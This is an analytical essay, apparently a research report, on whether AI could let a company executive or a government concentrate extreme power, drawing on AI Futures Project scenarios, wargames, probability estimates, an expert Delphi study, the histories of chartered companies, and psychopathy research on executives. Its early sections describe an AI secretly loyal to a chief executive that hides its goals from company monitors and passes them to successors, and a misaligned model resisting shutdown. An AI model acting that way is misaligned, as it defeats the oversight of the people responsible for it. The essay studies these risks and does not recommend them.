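All four conditions have to hold together, so the story is less likely than any one of them. Rule by an executive is more likely than this particular story, because he might get there in other ways. The AI Futures Project mentions a chief executive who makes the AI loyal to him more or less openly, through a vaguely worded model spec, while the employees who notice either support him or feel unable to stop him. He might also bring in a few helpers, who could do more than he could alone, but any of them might reveal the plan. A head of state could use many of the same methods.

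The assumption that alignment works helps the chief executive. If alignment were so hard that only a slowdown coordinated by the government could solve it, officials would be watching what goes on inside the companies, and AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive would be less likely to get away with anything. It also thinks a suitably worried government could prevent this sort of takeover much more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

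### What readers objected to

Readers who discussed the scenario online mostly criticized its politics. One doubted that slanting the news a little and hindering a few rivals could improve the chief executive's odds more than about tenfold, say from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. This reader argued that TikTok was never in a position to put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party in power, and that people who are losing power usually notice that something is wrong. Another pointed out that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but no evidence that AI could get a particular official to do a particular thing.

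Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its messages to each person, and that the chief executive begins with power and prestige. He had dropped an earlier ending, a military coup, because an AI able to defeat the armed forces could probably manage something less heavy-handed. The first reader partly conceded after learning that *AI 2027* rates the AI of that period as wildly superhuman at politics. The reader thought the plot would succeed more often than not if the AI were that good. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI could get that good at politics within a few years of an intelligence explosion, and on how much difference such skill would make, and there is little evidence on either question.

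A more damaging objection is that the chief executive's plot undermines the alignment he is relying on, however good or bad the AI is at politics. An AI with a secret loyalty must hide its goals from the company's monitors and pass them on to its successors. An AI that can do this for the chief executive can also do it for goals of its own. A chief executive who understood this would have a strong reason not to try.

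### How different assumptions change the ending

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from a world close to that of *AI 2027*, but the story unfolds very differently because several powerful AI systems compete and a misaligned model resists when OpenBrain tries to shut it down.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and countries deter one another by threatening to destroy each other's computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The team hopes a slower pace would reduce the concentration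 of power in countries as well as companies.

A slowdown like this would probably restrain companies more than governments. It would make any one company's lead less valuable, and only governments could negotiate and enforce the deal. A president who wanted to exceed the limits of his office might find some of the enforcement powers useful.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios that vary in whether AI-automated research makes capabilities grow rapidly and in how concentrated AI development is. CFG chooses the degree of concentration at the start, so the scenarios show what it might lead to but not how likely it is. CFG worries that power will concentrate among chip suppliers and data-centre owners as well as the companies that build models, and that the European Union will lose some of its economic security and sovereignty. It may not matter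 much to the EU whether an American company or the American government gains more.

### Games with companies and governments

In a wargame, the players representing companies and governments respond to one another, so no single writer controls the plot. *Intelligence Rising* is a board game about the race to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. With more players, the organisers can add Google or another technology company. A game lasts four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who helped create it, told Axios that attempts to make a shorter version hadn't worked, although an abbreviated game of about three hours exists. There is also an online version, but players tend to get distracted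 by email.

By 2024, facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years and found that reconciling a company's interests with its government's was a recurring problem. Axios reports that one of the biggest variables is who holds power in the United States, since a president in the game has a lot of influence over the outcome.

It is harder to know whether that would be true in reality, because the rules of a game determine what a president can do. If the American team can nationalise a company in one turn, governments will look strong. Companies will look strong if nationalisation takes three turns and their capabilities double every turn. A count of the winners of all 43 games would therefore largely reflect how the rules were set.

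The roughly 25 exercises that Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on for *AI 2027* have the same problem. A game can take more than six hours, and the players represent the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, the AI safety community and Europe. Another player acts as the AI, whose goals are drawn at random and may be aligned, misaligned or mixed.

One player described two games that differed mainly in which government was competent and deeply worried about AI. In the first, it was the American government, which led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, it was the Chinese government, which had much less leverage, and the AI won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that changing one assumption can reverse the result. The games also tested whether humans or AI would win, which has little bearing on whether a company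 or a government would gain more. Players representing companies were supposed to act as people expect real companies to act, so the games were unlikely to reveal anything surprising about companies.

Another player wished the game responded more realistically to creative strategies, instead of relying on the game master's quick rulings. This weakness matters especially for studying corporate takeovers, because a company can't win by having the biggest army. It would need to try something unusual, and its success would depend on the game master's snap judgement.

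Some exercises have no roles for companies. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Everyone plays a senior member of the US National Security Council, and together they recommend a response to the president. RAND wanted to know how the government should prepare, so this casting makes sense, but the results can't be used to compare companies with governments.

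Players in all these games also risk nothing, so they may be much bolder than real executives or presidents. An executive who attempted a coup could go to prison, and a president who seized a company could lose an election.

### Two estimates

Members of AI Futures Project, a small team, guessed at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming that AI doesn't take over by itself. Their answers ranged from 2% to 20%. The numbers would be higher if they included small groups as well as lone executives.

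A newer estimate covers governments too. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong forum user "nonplus", appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. It gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably obey their controllers.

The post lists routes to that outcome in a table, with the obstacles to each and an estimated probability. Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of the total probability. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes involving only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because such a leader would have to get past his own government.

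(The sentence with the 8% in it could also mean that every route involving a company leader, partnerships included, adds up to only 8%. The first reading fits better, because the reason given applies to a company acting without its government's help.)

nonplus arrived at these figures by mixing gut estimates with a simple model, and the inputs to the model were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a large guess into smaller ones can be useful. It forces the person guessing to think about each step, and it shows critics exactly where they disagree. But it adds no new evidence, and nonplus acknowledges that the ranges around the figures are wide.

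### Why the estimates don't confirm each other

The 8% estimate for company leaders falls within the 2% to 20% range, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the range is wide and the two estimates are of slightly different things.

AI Futures Project's estimate assumes only that AI doesn't take over, so it includes futures where nobody ever builds AI strong enough to rule a country with, and futures where governments slowed AI development to make it safe. A would-be dictator running a company would do badly in both. nonplus excludes futures without superintelligence, which should raise its estimate. The two estimates also cover different outcomes. An executive who ruled with ten close allies would count towards nonplus's estimate but not AI Futures Project's. AI Futures Project's would include a dictator whose own guards overthrew him after a year, but nonplus's probably wouldn't,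 because he would hardly have controlled the future.

Neither figure is a plain forecast. The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Someone who gives that a 50% chance would have to halve the estimate to 11.5%, then add some probability for the futures that nonplus excludes.

The estimates aren't independent, either. Kastner's scenario draws heavily on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, and Kastner thanks Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote that report, for their feedback. nonplus's estimate was published in Forethought's newsletter. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, an essay that urges more people to take up the subject, identifies only Forethought and two smaller efforts, one of them the writer's own, as working on it.

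When people rely on the same report, they tend to repeat its mistakes. If Forethought is wrong about how quickly armies will automate, for example, both estimates are probably too high. An estimate from military officers or historians of coups who had never read Forethought's work would be more useful than another from this group, even if it was cruder.

### The views of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study with a much larger group of participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them three times between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

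One of the 24 risks the experts considered was "power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems. On average, the experts put the chance that this will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 11% with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. When the researchers asked everyone to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, got more votes.

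The experts seem to think this problem is hard to fix. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can't easily reverse this. By contrast, the experts expected the same kind of countermeasures to cut the danger from competition between AI developers from about 17% to 7%.

The 18% covers more outcomes than dictatorship. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy, so a monopoly that overcharged its customers by more than $100 billion might count.

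| Outcome | Assumption | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | AI does not take over by itself | None given | 2% to 20% |
| Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | None given | About 23% |
| The same, through a company leader alone | As above | None given | About 8% |
| Power centralization causes a catastrophe | Companies and governments carry on as they are | 2030 | 18% |

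There are also reasons to think the 18% is too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no known forecasting record, and they gave probabilities only for risks in their own areas, which they may worry about more than other people do. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Power centralization was one of the subjects the experts disagreed about most, since there is no historical record to base an estimate on.

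The study doesn't separate companies from governments as possible winners, but its experts did rate who is responsible for dealing with each of the 24 risks. For most risks, they gave high ratings both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings don't show whom the experts trust, because the study defined responsibility partly by how much someone contributes to the harm. A company could get a high rating because it is the source of the danger.

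The researchers worry that companies and governments could fail together as safeguards. Competition gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and to lobby governments for weaker rules. Such lobbying is far from a president and an executive ruling jointly, but it shows why companies and governments can't simply be left to watch each other.

### How much worse corporate rule would have to be

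A smaller risk can still matter more if the outcome is worse. On nonplus's figures, company leaders acting alone account for 8 of the 23 points, which leaves 15 for all the other routes. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be gives its weight. The two sides weigh the same when

8 × badness of corporate rule = 15 × badness of the alternatives.

Corporate rule would therefore have to be 15/8, or about 1.9, times as bad as rule reached by the other routes to deserve equal worry, counting both how cruel it is and how long it lasts. If an executive and an authoritarian ruler would be equally bad once nobody could stop them, the other routes together deserve nearly twice as much worry.

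The 1.9 ratio is very sensitive to its inputs. Keeping the 15 points but replacing the 8 with AI Futures Project's range can only illustrate how much is uncertain, because the estimates rest on different assumptions. At 2%, corporate rule would have to be 7.5 times as bad to matter equally. At 20%, the ratio is 0.75, so executives would be the greater worry unless their rule was at least a quarter less bad.

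How partnerships are classified matters just as much. The 15 points for governments include one of the two largest routes, in which a head of government works with an AI company. If partnerships make up 5 of those points, a number invented for illustration, leaving them out gives governments 10 points and companies 8, and the ratio falls to 1.25. Counting them as corporate rule gives companies 13 points against 10 for governments, which makes companies the larger risk. The right classification depends on which partner has more power, and the president in Kastner's scenario would probably have misjudged that.

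## Companies that governed territory in the past

Between the seventeenth century and the early twentieth, European trading companies collected taxes, hanged criminals and fought wars in Asia and Africa. The largest governed more people than most kings did. Their history is good evidence that a company can come to rule and that its rule can be as harsh as a state's. But these companies ruled people far from home, and none took over its own country.

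### How the East India Company got Bengal

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I granted 218 London merchants a charter, which gave their new East India Company a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. According to the historian William Dalrymple (2015), the charter didn't mention governing territory but did let the company wage war. Later charters added more state powers. Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part I* lists the right to raise soldiers and make peace in 1661, sovereignty over Bombay in 1669 and the right to mint coins in 1677.

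These powers were of little use against a strong opponent. The company attacked the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, in 1686 and lost. Its chance came after a Persian invasion in 1739 had emptied the Mughal treasury and the empire had begun to break up. In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the company's troops, defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey. Dalrymple credits the victory to treachery, bankers and bribes more than to military skill. The victory brought the company £2.5 million and Clive £234,000.

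In August 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, gave the East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. About 30 million people lived there. The historian William Dalrymple calls this an "act of involuntary privatisation". Within a few years 250 company clerks, backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers, were effectively ruling Bengal. By 1803 the company had about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army.

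Such a small number of foreigners needed a lot of help to do this. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues, in a book reviewed by the magazine Open, that the company came to rule India because many Indians wanted it to. Merchants and bankers in particular feared raids and the collapse of their own states more than they feared the British. Dalrymple thinks support from Parliament was perhaps the most important reason. The British state sent ships and soldiers against the company's French rivals. Nearly a quarter of MPs owned shares in the company when they upheld the company's claim that the *diwani* belonged to it and not to the Crown.

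### When the company became a government

Historians disagree about when the East India Company changed from a trader to a ruler. Dalrymple dates the change to 1765, when he thinks a conventional company dealing in silks and spices became a colonial power. Philip Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that the company had been a kind of government long before that, and Peers (2012) found the case persuasive in a review of the book. By the late 1680s the company was at war with both Siam and Bengal and had recently put down a rebellion in Bombay. In Madras, its officials decided who could carry an umbrella, and it gave the city a mayor and twelve aldermen.

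If Dalrymple is right, people should watch for a single deal or victory that turns a company into a government. If Stern is right, they should watch for a company gaining government powers one at a time, with legal permission, because it can learn to rule before it conquers anything. Stern's account better explains why the company was ready to take Bengal. But taxing 30 million people is very different from ruling a few ports, and most of the harm came after 1765.

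### The famine of 1769–70

The monsoon failed in Bengal in August 1769, and almost no rain fell for six months. By the following summer, starving people who had walked to Calcutta were dying in its streets. According to Nick Robins's *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2012), the East India Company fed its army first and went on collecting taxes. In February 1771 its officials told London that they had collected slightly more than before. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, admitted that revenue had held up only because of "its being violently kept up to its former standard".

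The company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5% of a year's revenue. Its employees bought up rice as soon as the drought began, and some seized grain, including seed for the next year's planting, to sell in the cities. A rupee bought about 240 pounds of rice at the start of the famine and six pounds in June 1770. One junior employee made more than £60,000. In London, shareholders voted to raise their dividend to 12.5% in March 1771, the same month a London magazine reported the misery in Bengal.

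Nobody knows how many people died. Hastings guessed about 10 million, a third of the population, and many historians have repeated his figure. But there was no census, company officials seldom left Calcutta, and many of the missing had moved elsewhere in search of food. The historian Rajat Datta re-examined the records and suggests 1.2 million, and the demographer Tim Dyson also thinks 10 million very unlikely. Robins points out that even the lower figure exceeds the population of London at the time.

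The company's share of the blame is also in dispute. Robins calls the famine a man-made catastrophe. Bandopadhyay (2023), in *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces*, says most scholars think the company didn't directly cause the famine but did little to relieve it. He argues that the British did cause it. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, puts more weight on two years of erratic rain and a smallpox epidemic. He warns that calling famines man-made exaggerates what governments of the time could do, since they had little money and knew little about the places they governed.

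Part of the argument is about how heavily the company had taxed Bengal beforehand. Robins reports that revenue rose from £606,000 in the year before the company took over to £2.5 million two years later. Datta puts the rise in land revenue at only about 30%. If he is right, much of Robins' increase was probably money that had previously gone to the nawab. That would have hurt peasants less than a fourfold tax rise, though it still left less money in Bengal to deal with a bad harvest.

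Roy's point about ignorance is a fair defence of the slow relief, but it doesn't excuse the taxes. The company knew by November 1769 that the harvest was bad enough to reduce its revenue, and it raised the tax rate anyway. Most likely, the drought caused the shortage and the company made it deadlier, but nobody can say by how much.

No one in the company wanted Bengalis to starve. Adam Smith, whose *Wealth of Nations* appeared six years after the famine, thought a government run by merchants was bound to be indifferent to the people it ruled. Employees went to Bengal to make a fortune and leave, he wrote, and once they had gone they were "perfectly indifferent though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake".

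### How long it took to stop the company

The nawab of Bengal could no longer restrain the East India Company, since it had beaten his army. The company's directors in London could give orders, but letters took about six months to arrive. In 1766 the directors forbade their senior staff to take part in a private salt monopoly, but Clive kept it going until 1768.

Parliament had the power to act but had a financial reason not to. From 1767 the company paid the British government £400,000 a year out of Bengal's taxes. Bhambra (2025), in *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism*, writes that this money helped cut the land tax on Britain's property owners by a quarter. The state therefore had a share of the profits six years before it took any real control. Governments might have a similar reason not to act against AI companies if they buy stakes in them,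 as politicians have proposed.

News of the famine caused outrage in London, but the company's finances finally made Parliament act. By August 1772 the company had already borrowed from the Bank of England and was secretly telling the government that it needed at least another £1 million. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, describes the company as mismanaged rather than unstoppable, having nearly bankrupted itself within a few years of taking on a province. The government demanded the right to regulate the company in return for rescuing it.

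| Year | What the British state did | Years since 1765 |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act created a governor-general and a council to supervise the company's territories | 8 |
| 1784 | The India Act put the company's political decisions under a government board | 19 |
| 1813 | Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India | 48 |
| 1833 | Parliament ended its commercial business, leaving it to govern | 68 |
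| 1858 | The Crown took over its territories | 93 |

Control passed to the state long before the last of these dates. Raianu (2025) notes that Stern's book ends in the early nineteenth century, when a centralising state was already taking charge of the empire. The state completed its takeover after a rebellion in 1857 that began among the company's Indian soldiers. Punishing individuals proved harder than changing the law. Parliament impeached Hastings for misconduct in India, but the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial.

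Indians also suffered famines under state rule. Bhambra counts twelve famines in ninety years of company rule, and finds that they became more frequent and killed more people in the first forty years under the Crown. In 1901 the *Lancet*'s correspondent estimated that starvation and the diseases it brought had killed 19 million people in the previous decade. Bhambra blames British economic policy, which she contrasts with the Mughals' readiness to intervene. Roy objects that detailed famine records begin only in the mid-nineteenth century, which makes comparisons with earlier periods unreliable. He also points out that famines became rarer under British rule after about 1900, as officials learned to predict and relieve them.

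India offers the closest thing to a fair comparison, since the East India Company governed it first and the British state took over later. The state was not obviously better, and neither ruler had to answer to Indians. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines don't happen in working democracies, because governments that face elections and a free press are under strong pressure to prevent them. Britain had elections and a free press by the late nineteenth century, but the Indians who were going hungry couldn't vote in British elections.

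### The Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company used force to get a monopoly of nutmeg and mace, which then grew almost nowhere except the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. The islanders had signed agreements to sell only to the Dutch but went on trading with others. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, arrived with a fleet to take the islands. His men burned villages, and Japanese mercenaries beheaded more than forty of the leading islanders. Of about 15,000 people, perhaps 1,000 remained. The others died in the fighting or of hunger, fled by boat, or were enslaved in Batavia, the company's Asian headquarters. All of these numbers are rough.

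The company then divided the land among Dutch planters and shipped in enslaved people to grow the nutmeg. Only the directors in Amsterdam and the Dutch parliament, which had chartered the company in 1602 and given it the right to make war, could have restrained Coen, and the conquest was over before they could have heard of it. The directors rebuked him mildly and later sent him back for a second term. The Dutch state took over the bankrupt company in the 1790s but did not abolish slavery in the colony until 1860, nearly 240 years after the conquest.

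Of all these cases, Banda is the closest to what people fear from AI. The company could kill or expel nearly everyone because it had found other workers to replace them, who could not refuse. The Hudson's Bay Company, which held a charter over a huge part of Canada for two centuries, depended on Indigenous hunters for furs, so it had much less reason to drive them away.

### The Congo Free State

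King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo personally. In 1885 the major powers recognised him as sovereign of a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium, partly because he promised free trade and an end to slave-raiding. He leased large areas to concession companies, private firms with a monopoly on the rubber and ivory in their district, and his own administration held shares in several of them. Company agents and Leopold's army set each village a quota of wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men delivered the rubber. Soldiers cut off the hands of the dead, and sometimes of the living, to prove they hadn't wasted ammunition.

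In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild accepts estimates that the Congo's population fell by about half, or 10 million people, between 1880 and 1920. Nobody took a census at the start of that period, and some demographers think the fall was much smaller. The figure includes deaths from disease and a drop in births, and the period runs well past the end of Leopold's rule.

Nobody inside the Congo could overrule Leopold, and Belgium's parliament had no authority there. An American visitor, George Washington Williams, published a detailed protest in 1890, to little effect. About a decade later E. D. Morel, who worked for a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He realised that nobody was paying the Congolese for the rubber. His campaign and a British consul's report in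 1904 made the Congo an international scandal. Belgium annexed it in 1908, 23 years after Leopold took power.

Leopold is hard to classify, since he was a head of state who ran a colony as a private business. Voters and ministers limited what he could do in Belgium, and during his reign the country widened the vote and restricted child labour. The contrast with his colony is good evidence for the earlier argument that restraints matter more than titles, though it is imperfect because Leopold probably cared less about Africans than about Belgians in any case.

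The Congo also shows that rulers can abuse people whose labour they need. Leopold depended completely on Congolese labour, and he got it by terror. People are safer when a ruler needs their willing cooperation, as a shop needs customers, than when he needs only their work.

### Set beside totalitarian states

The worst states of the twentieth century killed more people than any company. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that Nazi Germany deliberately killed about 11 million civilians and prisoners, and that Stalin's Soviet Union killed about 6 million, or 9 million counting foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates that 36 million people died in the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The historian Frank Dikötter puts that famine's death toll at 45 million or more.

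Companies have lower total death tolls than governments mainly because they ruled fewer people. Mao governed about 650 million people, more than twenty times as many as the East India Company ruled in Bengal in 1769.

| Case | Population | Estimated loss | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1958–62 | 650 million | 36 to 45 million deaths | 6% to 7% |
| Bengal, 1769–70 | 30 million | 1.2 to 10 million deaths | 4% to 33% |
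| Congo, 1880–1920 | 20 million | 10 million fewer people | 50% |
| Banda Islands, 1621 | 15,000 | 14,000 dead, enslaved or fled | 93% |

By Datta's figure, the Bengal famine killed a somewhat smaller share of the population than Mao's famine did, and by Hastings' figure it killed about five times as large a share. Comparing percentages can mislead, because the Congo's losses built up over forty years and Banda's within months, and only the first two rows count deaths alone. Small places also produce extreme percentages, because an army could not empty a subcontinent the way it can an island. Mao had railways and telephones, which could have helped move grain to hungry districts, while Clive's successors had boats and bullock carts.

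Companies and totalitarian states killed for different reasons. Nazi Germany set out to exterminate Jews wherever it could reach them, even when it badly needed them as workers. No company has done anything comparable. Companies killed people who got in the way of profit, or let them die because saving them cost money. They also mostly left people's beliefs alone, whereas totalitarian states sent people to camps for a joke or a diary. Rule by a company has been as deadly as rule by a totalitarian state for some populations, but not as intrusive.

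These are also the notorious cases. Other chartered companies governed with much less bloodshed, or went bankrupt before they could do much harm. The notorious cases are enough to prove that corporate rule is sometimes terrible, but not that it usually is.

### What AI would change

The East India Company relied on Indian soldiers and lost its territories in 1858, after many of them rebelled. A company with an obedient AI army would not face that danger, so the East India Company's fall is a poor guide to how such a company would lose power.

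The East India Company's clerks were a different sort of weakness, because employees who ignored their orders did much of the looting in Bengal. AI clerks would not buy up rice for themselves unless someone told them to, but they would also collect a tax during a famine without hesitation. A company using them would have far better information than the East India Company had, so it could prevent a famine more easily and would have no excuse if it didn't. Whether the people it governed were better off would depend much more on what its leaders wanted.

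AI would not by itself free a company from the law. The old companies could raise armies because government charters allowed them to, and no AI company has anything like that. However, the East India Company's charter had to be renewed, and Parliament used the renewals to take away privileges such as its monopoly. An ordinary modern company's right to exist does not expire, so a legislature that wants to restrain it has to take the initiative.

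In 1803 the East India Company had twice as many soldiers as the British army, but it never threatened to use them against Britain. They were thousands of miles away, with the Royal Navy in between, and the company's directors and shareholders lived in London, where the government could arrest them. Company men who came home rich bought seats in Parliament instead. An AI company's executives would be just as easy to arrest at first, so they too would probably find it easier to gain influence at home and control in foreign countries with weak governments.

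Governments absorbed the English and Dutch companies partly because both ran out of money. After 1765, the British government took eight years to pass its first serious law regulating the English company, and it might have taken longer if the company hadn't needed rescuing. A company that AI had made immensely profitable might never need a loan.

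## Personality studies of business and political leaders

The argument that an executive with unchecked power would be about as bad as an authoritarian ruler depends on business not bringing kinder people to the top than politics does. The popular claim that one chief executive in five is a psychopath comes from a study that was not about chief executives, but it has led many people to suspect that business brings worse people to the top. Better evidence suggests that psychopathy is rare among managers, though perhaps more common than among the public. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for politicians.

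### Three ways to measure psychopathy

Most researchers treat the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, by the psychologist Robert Hare, as the standard test for psychopathy. A trained rater interviews someone, reads their records and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse, impulsivity and juvenile delinquency. The records help the rater catch people who lie well. Researchers usually count a total of 30 or more, out of 40, as psychopathy. But Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, so it gives a lot of weight to crime and a disorderly life. A ruthless person with a clean record and a steady career could score fairly low.

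Questionnaires are cheaper because people describe themselves. One of the most common, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised, includes fearlessness, calm under stress and social influence in the total, so confidence moves a manager towards a high score even if they aren't cruel to anyone. Scores are scaled so that the public averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If they follow a bell curve, about 7% of ordinary people score 65 or more.

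Presidents and prime ministers rarely take either kind of test, so researchers ask biographers or political scientists to rate them instead. Those ratings partly reflect what the experts think of a politician's record.

The choice of measure can change the estimated rate of psychopathy severalfold. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples with a total of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. The rate was 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist or a version of it, and 5.4% in the others. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to the same 682 people and put the rate at only about 0.55%. Comparing executives' questionnaire results with the public's checklist scores will therefore show a gap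 even if the two groups are identical.

### Managers at seven American companies

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, used the Psychopathy Checklist on 203 managers and professionals whom seven companies had picked for management training. Paul Babiak, who worked for the companies as a consultant, had met them all and scored them from his notes. Eight of them, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more. Four-fifths scored 3 or less, meaning they had almost no psychopathic traits. The average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders.

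After Babiak and his co-authors converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, the managers' average was slightly lower than the public's. However, about 3% of the managers passed the threshold for psychopathy, compared with only 0.2% of the public. This fifteenfold difference is based on about six managers and one of the 514 people in the community sample.

Even in a random sample, eight cases out of 203 would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 8%. This sample wasn't random, because few companies let researchers assess their staff for psychopathy. Nobody else scored the managers independently, either.

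High scorers were no more common in senior jobs than in junior ones. The sample included 21 chief executives, presidents and heads of divisions. Nine people scored 25 or more, and none of the seven whose ranks the paper lists held one of those jobs.

Colleagues thought managers with high psychopathy scores communicated well and had good strategic ideas, but were poor team players (a correlation of −0.71). Their bosses also rated their work lower (−0.41). These correlations may be exaggerated, because Babiak scored the managers after talking to their bosses, peers and subordinates, so the same complaints could have led to both high psychopathy scores and bad reviews. Still, the companies had the bad reviews on file and kept treating some of these people as future leaders.

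### Where "one in five" came from

In September 2016 Nathan Brooks, a doctoral student at Bond University in Australia, presented research at a psychology conference in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's press release *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* reported that 21% of 261 supply chain management professionals, who bought goods and services for companies, had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. Procurious' trade article *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?* put the number with these traits at 55.

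Journalists overstated the seniority of the people studied. The Independent called them "corporate bosses", and CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* placed them in "the CEO office". CBS News also described them as senior American executives, but Sanz-García and colleagues list them as members of an Australian organisation.

The press also compared the 21% with a rate of 1% for the public, which is close to what the checklist gives. But Brooks and his colleagues used the questionnaire, with a cut-off of 65, which about 7% of the public would also pass. The buyers' rate was therefore roughly three times the public's, not twenty times as the press's comparison implied. The widely repeated comparison with prisoners has the same flaw, because studies of prisoners almost always use the checklist.

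About a week after the conference, Brooks and his professor, Katarina Fritzon, published a review paper suggesting that up to a fifth of executives had the hallmarks of a psychopath. The journal retracted it in June 2017 because of copied text, not because of the data. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had accidentally paraphrased another student's thesis, believing it was Brooks's. The researchers published the data separately in a book chapter, Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues' *Problem personalities in the workplace*. The retraction therefore doesn't refute the finding about buyers. It also has little to do with chief executives, for whom there was never any evidence.

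People kept repeating the claim anyway. According to Scientific American, a British firm used it in an advertisement for a "Psychopathic New Business Media Sales Executive Superstar". In 2021 Simon Croom, another member of the team, gave a lower figure of 12% for senior corporate leaders, but the Big Think article that quotes him also mentions one in five chief executives. *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (2021), by Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, also reported a link between psychopathy and seniority, which Babiak and his co-authors had looked for and not found.

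WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a small study in which Günter Stahl and two co-authors applied the psychopathy checklist to six chief executives involved in some of the largest frauds in history. All six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. The sample is too small to establish how common psychopathy is among chief executives, but it shows that someone can do enormous damage without meeting the definition.

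### Whether these traits help people rise

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found that psychopathic people were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly worse at leading. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that "there is simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

Men with psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to lead, and other people rated them as slightly more effective. Women with the same traits were no more likely to lead and got worse ratings. The relationship was also nonlinear. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that a moderate level of these traits may be best for a leader, because some boldness helps with hard decisions but recklessness and nastiness do not.

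Even a weak correlation between psychopathic traits and promotability can matter when very few people become leaders. If the correlation is 0.1, leaders' average score on those traits is 0.1 × *i* standard deviations above the public's, where *i* is how many standard deviations leaders average above the public on promotability.

| Who becomes a leader | *i* | Leaders' average | Share of leaders in the public's top 2.3% for psychopathic traits |
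|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| One person in a thousand | 3.4 | 0.34 | 4.7% |
| One person in a million | 5.0 | 0.50 | 6.5% |

The correlation is invented, and the calculation assumes that the link stays the same as scores rise. The curve that Landay and her co-authors found gives some reason to doubt that. But even extreme competition only roughly triples the share of high scorers in this example, so it doesn't fill the top jobs with psychopaths.

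Studies of ordinary managers may not fully describe the leaders of young technology companies, though, because founders aren't promoted into their jobs. *Narcissism and psychopathy linked to entrepreneurial mindsets* (Petrova, 2026) reports a survey in which working adults who scored high on narcissism and psychopathy also described themselves as more entrepreneurial. But people who think well of themselves might describe themselves this way whether or not they ever start a company.

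Power may also change people. The British Psychological Society raises this possibility about a survey in which managers scored higher than other workers, because the researchers measured everyone only once. If management makes people more callous, a leader could pass every test on the way up and become dangerous later.

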